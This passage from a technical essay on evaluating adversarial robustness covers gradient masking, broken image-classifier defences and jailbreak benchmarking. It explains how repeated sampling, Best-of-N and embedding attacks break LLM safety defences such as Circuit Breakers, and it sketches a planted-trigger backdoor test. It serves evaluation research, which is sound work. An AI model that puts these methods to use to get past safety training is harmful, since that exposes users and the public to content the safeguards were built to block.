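| No-op | Fails | Fails |
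| One random draw | Succeeds 28% of the time | Succeeds 28% of the time |
| Ten random draws | Succeeds 96% of the time | Succeeds 96% of the time |
| FGSM | Succeeds | Fails |
| PGD from the original image | Succeeds | Fails |

In the last column, random noise beats both gradient attacks, which indicates gradient masking. The gradient attacks also return their input unchanged when given an unlimited budget, which is another sign of masking. The remedy is to compute the gradient from the unrounded $p$ and check the result against the rounded output.

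Random search does well here only because the image has two values. Suppose it had 3,072, like a CIFAR-10 image, and $p$ were 0.5 plus the average of one half of them minus the average of the other half. With the same margin and budget, the best change would still lower $p$ from 0.55 to 0.35. But random changes mostly cancel out in high dimensions, and one would have to be 24 standard deviations from the average to fool the classifier. With rounding, the no-op, random noise, FGSM and PGD would then all score zero, so checking their order would not reveal a problem.

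The unlimited-budget check would still expose the problem, as would a random search that Carlini and colleagues recommend. The search starts with points far from the original image and moves closer each time it finds an error. In the 3,072-value example, the model would classify about half of all completely random images as "not a cat", while PGD with the same freedom to change the image would find no errors. Carlini and colleagues suggest running the search on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand draws for each.

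### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used violations like these to diagnose published defences. They list four signs of gradient masking:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones
- an attack with an unlimited budget falls short of 100%
- random search, with 100,000 draws or more, finds errors that gradient attacks miss

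Every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one of these signs.

They then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven turned out to depend on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Here are four of the seven, with the robust accuracy that each defence's designers reported and the accuracy under the new attacks:

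| Defence | What obscured the gradient | Reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | A step with no useful gradient | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images | A step with no useful gradient, and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

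Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, as with the rounded output above. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

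This defence's original results already showed one of the four signs. A white-box attack left it with 80% accuracy, but adversarial images made using another network reduced its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access should have done at least as well as one without. The 30% is also lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding, so the encoding seems to have made the network less robust.

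Random defences require a different method of attack. If a defence resizes every image by a random amount, the gradient for one size is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The designers of the resizing defence considered a stronger attack over more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend cleans up each image with a generative model, and the computation is so long that the gradient vanishes during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues got round this with BPDA as well.

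The two defences that did not obscure their gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their reported accuracy. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, who had tested for all four signs in their own evaluation.

### A defence that did better under attack

Reviewers kept missing these signs. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre, which filters each input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) lists the results that should have alerted reviewers to a broken evaluation. On a dataset of spoken words, Sabre's accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM, 95.40% under 7 steps of PGD and 95.68% under 20 steps. Accuracy should have fallen as the attacks got stronger. Sabre's paper also reported about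 92.66% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image plain grey. GPT-4 spotted both problems when Carlini gave it a checklist and screenshots of the paper.

The cause was one line of code in the evaluation, which applied BPDA to Sabre's filter. The filter already had a useful gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a poor one. When Carlini removed that line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

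Sabre's developers released three more versions, and Carlini broke each of them. The second version added a rounding step with an approximate gradient that pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. The third rounded values to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini removed the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, and accuracy was again 0%. In the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, accuracy fell to 4%.

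### Violations without a bug

An attack can also do worse than the no-op when the code is correct. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception network on FGSM images and found that it then classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they call label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to read the label from the changed image. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even without correct labels and attributes it to one-step adversarial training in general.

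Label leaking doesn't come from a programming error, but the high accuracy it produces is still weak evidence of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label. With a budget of 16 out of 255, this network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack, but only 1.5% under the iterative version of the same attack.

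One-step attacks can also get weaker as the budget grows. An undefended Inception network had an accuracy of 27.2% under the one-step attack at a budget of 8, and 29.5% at 16. The attack always uses its whole budget, so doubling the budget doubles the length of its step, which can overshoot the nearest error. The iterative attack takes small steps and didn't have this problem, reducing accuracy to 1.8% at a budget of 8 and 0.7% at 16.

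A one-step attack can also legitimately beat an iterative one when the attacker has no access to the target model. Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial images from iterative attacks transferred less well to other networks than those from one-step attacks. The usual explanation is that taking many steps fits the change too closely to the network used to compute it. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) supports this explanation with a mathematical argument. Checking that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks is therefore a test for white-box evaluations, and the 2017 competition could not have relied on it because the defences were secret.

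### Planting an error

The checks so far depend on noticing an odd result. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing the attack directly. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial image is guaranteed to exist within the budget, then run the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

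Their test uses the fact that most image classifiers consist of many layers that turn an image into a list of features, followed by one linear layer that turns the features into a label. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random "inner" points around the image, all somewhat closer to it than the budget allows, and one "boundary" point at the very edge of the budget.
2. Run all of these points, and the image itself, through the defended network, and record their features.
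3. Train a new linear layer to answer 0 for the image and the inner points, and 1 for the boundary point. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Put the new layer in place of the old one. The boundary point is now an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and gets a different label from the original image.
5. Run the original attack on the altered network, and record whether it finds any point labelled 1.

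The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The test keeps every layer except the last, so anything in the earlier layers that obscures the gradient in the real defence should also obscure it in the test.

The test also runs a random attack as a control, with about as many draws as the real attack has queries. If the new layer assigns label 1 to a large part of the permitted region, almost any attack will find an error there, so a score of 0.95 shows very little when random guessing scores 0.9. An evaluator can make the test harder by using more inner points or moving the dividing line closer to the boundary point, which shrinks the region of errors. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack passes, then checking that random guessing still does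 much worse.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and usually 999 inner points per image. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and the team broke the other two. For one of them, the original attack scored 0.04, which means it missed the planted error on 96% of images. Part of the network was still in training mode, so it behaved differently during the attack. After the team fixed this and ran PGD for 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

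The other newly broken defence used a detector, which rejects images that look adversarial. An attack then has to fool the classifier without setting off the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues test attacks in two ways. In one, they plant an error that the detector accepts. In the other, they plant one that it rejects, and the attack must find a rejected error. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck, but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

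The result of 11 out of 13 shows that the test would have caught most of the known failures. It does not estimate how often published evaluations are wrong, because researchers had already broken most of these defences.

### What a passed check leaves open

Two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed the planted-error test. In one case, the random attack succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy to reveal anything. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label. When the classifier already mislabelled an image, the attack sometimes changed the prediction to the correct label. The test could not detect this problem because the altered network makes no mistakes on the original images.

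Kurakin and colleagues recommended using the predicted label to avoid label leaking. An evaluator can follow that advice safely by counting every image the classifier already gets wrong as a success for the attacker and attacking only the rest.

An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 0.95, which suggests even stronger attacks exist. The test also needs changes for classifiers that don't end in a linear layer, and it may be impossible for some designs.

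An attack with no perturbation budget can fall short of 100% success for reasons that are hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran two automated gradient attacks without a budget on six published defences, using ten images for each. Both attacks failed on at least two of the ten images for every defence. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six robustness evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the attacks get stuck, but they don't show how much a better attack would lower accuracy at the normal budget of 8/255.

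Random search can also miss errors. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. They describe their whole checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, since an ineffective defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all.

### Language models

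Several of these checks work less well for language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that, at the time, even attacks with no limit on the prompt could not break models without considerable manual effort. An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, because the attacker can submit a picture of something else. But nobody knows in advance whether any prompt will make a language model produce the harmful answer, so a success rate below 100% could mean either a weak attack or a robust model.

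Comparing gradient attacks with gradient-free ones is also less informative for language models, because a prompt is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) and a gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of swapping one token for another. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports that its gradient-free search matches gradient-based attacks and succeeds nearly 100% of the time on several open models. A gradient-free attack that does as well as a gradient attack on a language model, or somewhat better, is therefore weak evidence of gradient masking.

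Evaluators can avoid the problem of separate tokens by attacking the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts tokens, because these can be changed smoothly. An ordinary user cannot alter embeddings, but an evaluator with the model's parameters can, and a failure there is worth investigating. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes such a failure in Circuit Breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal representations. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the embedding attack from the defence's original evaluation and achieved a 100% success rate on both released models, so the original attack had been much too weak.

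Some parts of the expected order still hold for text. For instance, repeated sampling cannot do worse with 100 tries than with the first 10. An attack should also work on a model known to be vulnerable. For image classifiers, researchers can use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs little tuning, but *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) notes that jailbreak evaluation has no equivalent yet. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows why one is needed. It reports success rates above 90% against most of the defences it tested, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

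In a planted-error test for language models, evaluators might train a model to comply whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, then check whether an attack finds that phrase. The test's difficulty would be hard to set. If no other wording made the model even slightly more likely to comply, strong and weak attacks alike would fail because they would have nothing to guide their search.

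## When does a weak baseline flatter a new attack?

Researchers who propose a new attack usually choose and run the baseline themselves, and a weak baseline makes the new attack look better. In a fair comparison, the baseline gets as many tries as the new attack, has the same access to the target and is judged by the same definition of success. In published comparisons of jailbreaks, the new method often gets dozens or hundreds of tries, while the baseline, a direct request, gets only one.

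### Many tries against one

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability $p$ each time someone sends it. If the responses are independent, the chance that all $K$ of them fail is $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.03$, the model refuses 97 times out of 100, but someone who sends the request 50 times has a 78% chance of getting an answer. With $p = 0.01$ and 392 tries, the chance is 98%. The attacker does not need to change the request or learn anything from the refusals.

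Jailbreak benchmarks usually count a prompt as broken if any of its $K$ responses succeeds, and report the share of prompts broken. This share can't be calculated from the average of $p$ alone, because $p$ varies between prompts. For example, two models that both comply 20% of the time on average would get the same expected score from a single response per prompt. If the first has $p = 0.2$ on every prompt, 50 tries would break nearly all of them. If the second always complies with a fifth of the prompts and never with the rest, its score stays at 20% however many times the attacker tries.

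Real models fall between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. On each prompt, the chance of failure shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts improved much more slowly on most models, because a few prompts had a tiny $p$ and held out for a very long time. A simple case shows the size of the effect. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share of prompts still unbroken after $K$ tries is

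$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

After 10 tries, that leaves 9.1% of prompts unbroken. If every prompt had the average value, $p = 0.5$, only 0.1% would be left.

An attack's ranking can depend on the number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that makes random changes to the text was weaker on a single try but had overtaken the other by 15 tries. They model how $p$, the chance that a single try succeeds, varies across prompts with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of prompts still unbroken after $K$ tries falls roughly as $K^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have a $p$ close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many tries would reduce the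 unbroken share by about 60%. Using 100 tries per prompt, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

### Two unequal comparisons

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a claim by Huang and colleagues that their method had a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for a leading rival. The method from Huang and colleagues left the prompts unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model then chose the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. The rival used gradients to optimise a string of text added to the prompt for 500 steps, then collected a single response.

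With 392 tries, an attack can reach a success rate of 0.89 even if each try rarely works. If $p$ were the same for every prompt, 0.56% would be enough. The two scores therefore do not show which method is more effective per try. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the strings the rival method produced during its 500 steps and count a success if any of them worked. The methods would still need different access, since Huang and colleagues' attacker has to control the sampling settings and the rival method requires access to the model's parameters.

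Huang and colleagues' method never changes the prompt, so it is nearly a repeated-sampling baseline itself. To test whether the settings added anything, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each prompt under every setting, on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response was about 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with temperature, the main setting for randomness. A higher temperature reduced $p$, the chance that a single response succeeds, for many prompts but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-response average, but the small increases mattered far more over 49 tries. The high score therefore came from combining randomness with many tries. No setting made the model much more likely to comply on a given try,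 except perhaps the highest temperatures.

Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreak methods counted a jailbreak as successful on a prompt if any of about 50 tries worked. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of prompts, compared with 31% for the direct request, which got only one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts, unmodified, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded on 83% of them. Against this baseline, the best jailbreak's lead falls from 57 points to 5. Most of the other methods scored below 60%, so they did worse than repeating the direct request.

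The 5-point difference is not reliable, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues. They expected the two judges to agree on most responses but did not check. The harmless prompts in Chu and colleagues' set also narrow the gap. The baseline also uses an unusually high temperature of 2.0, so only an attacker who can set the temperature can use it. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the original 57-point gap to the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that any new attack scored on its best of $K$ tries should have to beat $K$ samples of the unmodified prompt.

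### How strong is repeated sampling?

In a later experiment, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They judged the responses in three ways and tested eight jailbreak methods on the same requests.

| Judge | Unmodified request, 1 response | Unmodified request, 100 responses | Best of the eight jailbreaks |
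|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Qwen3 with written scoring rules | 0% | 50% | 30% |

Repeated sampling beat every jailbreak under every judge, although the highest-scoring jailbreak was different under each judge. This comparison unfairly favours the baseline, since no jailbreak got more than 25 responses per request and several got only one. But it shows how misleading a single-response baseline of 0% can be.

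The scores also differ greatly between judges, partly because repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successes, 100 refusals have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. The phrase list counts any response without a listed refusal as a success, including some that were incoherent. One of the researchers read the responses and found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests. That check was informal, but it supports the Qwen3 figure more than the other two.

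Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much a ranking depends on the number of tries. On Vicuna 7B, with Qwen3 as the judge, an attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario scored 32% with one response, while an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When both had at most five responses, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rephrasing 16%. If the fictional scenario had worked with the same 32% probability on every request, five tries would have given about 85%, so its success probability probably varied a good deal between requests. Rephrasing may have declined partly because it also went from five starting points to one, which changed how it searched.

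*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on five models from 2024 and 2025, with a limit of 100 calls to the target model per request. The simplest repeated attack was Best-of-N, which makes a new random change to the request's text for each try. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it as a stronger baseline than plain resampling. On Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N broke 43.5% of requests within five calls, while an attack that uses a second language model to search for better prompts broke 60.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N broke 96.0% and the other attack broke 91.5%.

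Averaged over the five models, Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3% of requests and beat six of the seven attacks that use a second language model. On GPT-4o, however, it succeeded on only 54.5% and lost to five of those seven. Two other simple attacks, both small sets of handwritten templates, did better on average, at 90.7% and 88.5%, with no more than eight calls per request. He and colleagues did not test resampling the unmodified request, so their results don't show how much of Best-of-N's success came from the random changes and how much from the 100 tries.

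### Matching calls or computing

Two attacks that call the target equally often can use very different amounts of computation. The strongest attack in He and colleagues' comparison succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 calls to the target, but it may call its own language model many times before each of those calls.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore compare attacks by floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. They count the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that helps write prompts. Each step of their gradient-based attack counts as one query, but it computes a gradient and tries 128 candidate strings on the target. On a base model with no safety training, this attack and two simpler ones broke every prompt within ten queries. But to break half the prompts, the gradient attack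 needed 59 trillion operations per prompt, while an attack that picks from a few fixed templates needed 9 trillion. On the 7B version of Qwen2.5, the figures were 400 trillion and 23 trillion.

This matters for repeated sampling because each response takes little compute. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one optimisation step can take up to 100 times as much compute as one more response. At that upper limit, the 500 steps that Huang and colleagues gave the rival method would use as much compute as 50,000 responses to the unmodified prompt. With that many tries, even a $p$ of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of success. The same paper reports that sampling more responses can match an optimisation attack's usual results with as little as a hundredth of the compute, and that the ranking of models by robustness changes once attackers sample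 repeatedly.

He and colleagues prefer to count calls to the model, because outsiders can't measure the computing that a closed model uses and each call exposes the attacker to rate limits and account suspension. Their argument is convincing when the attacker can reach the model only through a company's service. An attacker who has downloaded an open model has no such limits and mainly pays for computing. Whether the baseline should match the new attack in calls or in computing therefore depends on the threat model.

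Holding every attack to the same budget can also be unfair to some, as the rephrasing attack's loss of its starting points suggests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements published attacks, keeps each attack's original settings for this reason and reports the average number of tokens per query next to the success rate. This reproduces each method faithfully, but a reader still cannot tell how an attack with a small budget would have done with a larger one.

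### Attackers who retry

One defence of best-of-$K$ scores is that real attackers retry. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can automate thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed, so a test with one response per prompt understates the risk. Nguyen and colleagues' results support this argument, since a model that refused all 50 requests when asked once answered many of them within 100 tries. An organisation deciding whether to release a model may well be right to measure success over many tries.

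But an attacker who can retry a jailbreak can also retry the plain request. A best-of-$K$ score measures the risk from the whole procedure, and only a baseline with the same $K$ shows how much the jailbreak contributed. Suppose that a jailbreak triples the chance of success per try on every prompt, from 1% to 3%:

| Tries | Unmodified request | Jailbreak | Jailbreak's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
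| 50 | 39.5% | 78.2% | 38.7 points |
| 392 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 points |

If the baseline got only one try, the jailbreak would appear to gain 77 points at 50 tries and 99 at 392. Giving both the same number of tries, $K$, removes this exaggeration, but the gain still depends on $K$. A researcher could make the same jailbreak look impressive by reporting results at 50 tries, or nearly useless by reporting them at 392. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing both success rates at every number of tries, or by comparing the average number of tries needed for a success, which here is 100 for the plain request and 33 for the jailbreak.

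*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports the share of responses that break the rules, with and without the attack, rather than the share of prompts broken at least once. Extra tries do not inflate this score, so the two figures remain comparable even if one condition has more responses than the other. But neither figure shows what a persistent attacker would achieve, because that depends on how $p$ varies between prompts.

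### Privacy attacks that lost to guessing

Research on privacy attacks has lacked a different baseline, an attacker who never consults the model. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data, for example to find copyrighted material or test questions that leaked into training. Researchers test an attack on some items that were in the training data, called members, and some that were not. The baseline attacker should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

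*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested this assumption on eight published datasets. Its "blind" attacks used only the items and never queried a model. On all eight, they scored higher than the best published attack, which had access to a model. The first five rows of the table give the share of members found when the attack wrongly flags 5% (WikiMIA) or 1% (the others) of non-members. The last three give the AUROC, for which chance is 50%.

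| Dataset | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI, image captions | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wikipedia | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | 74.5% | 75.3% |

The flaw was in how researchers built the datasets. Many companies don't disclose their training data, and even public training sets often have no held-out portion. Researchers therefore collected the non-members afterwards, and these differed from the members in ways that had nothing to do with the model. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later found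 52.3% of members, more than the best published attack. A classifier based on which words appeared in each text found 94.7%.

Some differences were much harder to foresee. The Gutenberg dataset's designers had matched the books by publication date, but Project Gutenberg had changed the format of the header it adds to each book, including a file extension that changed from .htm to .html. In LAION-MI, the designers had machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, so stray Russian letters and unusual spaces appeared almost only among the members.

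The eight results vary in strength. On three datasets the blind attack won by less than one percentage point, which is better described as a tie. Without the header, the blind attack found 16.6% of the Gutenberg members, far above the 1% expected by chance but below the published attack's 18.8%. Das and colleagues had to recreate the Gutenberg dataset and the first two arXiv datasets in the table because the originals were not public.

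The blind attacks also didn't always have the same access as the attacks they were compared with. Most of them learned from labelled examples of members and non-members, which an attack that simply applies a threshold to the model's loss doesn't need. Using labels was legitimate because Das and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could separate the two groups without the model, though it would be unfair in a test of which attack is better. Their results show that a high score on these datasets is no evidence that an attack extracts anything from the model, although the published attacks may still do so.

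Some researchers had already tried to repair their datasets. Meeus and colleagues first used arXiv papers from March 2023 as non-members and all earlier ones as members, then built a new version whose members came only from February 2023. The best published result fell from 5.9% to 2.5%, and the best blind result from 10.6% to 2.7%. The new version removed most of the difference in dates, but papers from March were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. It also tests an attack only on member papers from a single month.

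Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers divided the data at random before training. The Pile, a large public collection of text, has an official test set, and developers have trained several open models on the rest. For larger models, they suggest DataComp and DataComp-LM, two projects that trained models on random samples of much bigger collections. If the developers filtered the training sample, evaluators have to apply the same filter to the non-members, or the two groups will differ again. Where no random split exists, Das and colleagues advise evaluators to compare every attack with the strongest blind attack they can build.

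## When do weak reference attacks flatter a defence?

A defence can earn a high score by facing attacks that would hardly have hurt any system. Take a defence that keeps 95% accuracy against each of 100 weak attacks and 20% against each of 45 strong ones. Its average is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.95 + 45 \times 0.20}{145} = 71.7\%,$$

but an attacker who runs any of the strong attacks brings it down to 20%.

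As the earlier example with ten no-op entries showed, no-op attacks pull the average towards clean accuracy. If a defence averages $M$ against $n$ attacks and has a clean accuracy of $C$, its average after $m$ people enter the no-op attack is

$$\frac{nM + mC}{n+m}.$$

Adding no-ops to the pool does not change the worst-case score, which is the accuracy against the attack that hurts the defence most. For the defence above, that score stays at 20%.

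Weak attacks can also change which defence ranks first. Suppose defence A classifies 98% of images correctly when they are clean and 20% under strong attacks, while defence B gets 90% and 50%. If the weak attacks don't lower either defence's accuracy, A has the higher average accuracy when they make up more than 79% of the pool.

### The winning defence of 2017

After the 2017 competition, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against its most damaging attack.

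| Defence | Rank | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| iyswim | 2 | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 0.915 | 0.267 |
| erko | 4 | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 0.911 | 0.068 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| Best baseline | 56 | 0.773 | 0.019 |

One attack fooled the winning defence on 88% of the images. That attack caused 13% of the defence's mistakes, but because it was one of 145, leaving it out would have raised the defence's average accuracy only from 95.3% to 95.9%. The entry in 24th place had the best worst-case score. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model can be accurate against most attacks and still be easily fooled by anyone who finds the right one.

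The winning defence was a denoiser, a neural network that estimates the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it before an ordinary classifier classifies it. The TSAIL team trained the denoiser on 20,000 photographs altered with FGSM and the basic iterative method, using many networks to compute the gradients. Many of the attacks in the contest were probably similar to these.

Other researchers soon tested the same method with full access to it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 75% to 0% with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, also reached 0%, with a budget of 4/255. Because the denoiser has usable gradients, they could run ordinary PGD on the denoiser and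 classifier together. The denoiser's designers had assumed an attacker who did not know it was there.

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the model's true loss under attack and the loss which that particular attack measures. In terms of accuracy, the denoiser's obscurity to its original evaluation was 75 points. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy with the original evaluation, and their stronger attacks barely lowered it.

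These white-box results don't contradict the contest's results, because the contest's attackers had no access to the defences. But the worst-case score of 11.8% came from the contest itself.

### Average or minimum?

A defence's average score over the submitted attacks is its expected accuracy against someone who picks one of those attacks at random. A real attacker who knows the defence would pick the attack that lowers its accuracy most, which gives the worst-case score. One who doesn't know the defence would sensibly pick the attack with the best record against defences in general. Neither the average nor the worst-case score measures accuracy against that attacker, although it is the one the 2017 rules were meant to cover.

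A defence's average score is more stable than its worst-case score. With 145 attacks in the pool, one more can move the average by at most 0.7 points, but it could take a worst-case score from 54% to zero. Moraes's high worst-case score may only mean that no entrant computed gradients on a similar network. Uesato and colleagues broke the denoiser with their attack, but still consider it real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and don't know which defence it uses.

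Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence and try to bypass it. They add that even under a black-box threat model, an attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against attackers with full access also tend to fail against attackers without it.

I think the minimum is the better score for any claim about security, since an attacker can choose which attack to use. But it is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a defence tested against three attacks has had fewer chances to fail than one tested against 145.

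There are also two ways to take a minimum. Kurakin and colleagues averaged over the images first and then took the lowest result. If one attack fools a defence on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half, this gives 50%. An attacker who can try both on each image would succeed every time. Taking the minimum separately for each image captures this, and it can never give a higher figure:

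$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a \in A}\,[d(a(I_k)) = y_k] \;\le\; \min_{a \in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}[d(a(I_k)) = y_k].$$

The 2018 competition used the per-image version when scoring models by distance. This version suits an attacker who can check whether an attempt has worked.

### Attacks made for another model

DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences (Ling et al., 2019), shows how misleading a weak evaluation can be. It generated adversarial images on an undefended model and tested the defended models on the same images, so none of the attacks took account of the defence. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) compares this to testing one cipher with a method designed to break another.

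Reusing adversarial images made for another model can make even an unprotected model look robust. In Szegedy and colleagues' transfer test, a second network misread only 6.6% of the images that had fooled the first, so swapping the networks would have looked like a defence with over 93% robust accuracy.

DEEPSEC then averaged the results. A defence called NAT had the highest average on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had shown it to be weaker than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training under every norm. The averages also mixed threat models in a way that matches no realistic attacker. As Carlini explains, a robustness of 60% describes an attacker who picks a norm at random ($L_\infty$ half the time, $L_2$ 45% of the time, and otherwise $L_0$, which counts the changed values), then picks an attack at random, and fails 60% of the time.

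DEEPSEC's attacks were weaker than they should have been. On an MNIST model, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, while Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC also tried an image on the defended models only if it had already fooled the undefended one. This made a weak attack appear to beat its stronger, iterative version, by 39% to 16.3%. The 39% came from 134 images and the 16.3% from 1,000, so about 52 and 163 images, respectively, fooled the defence.

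### AutoAttack

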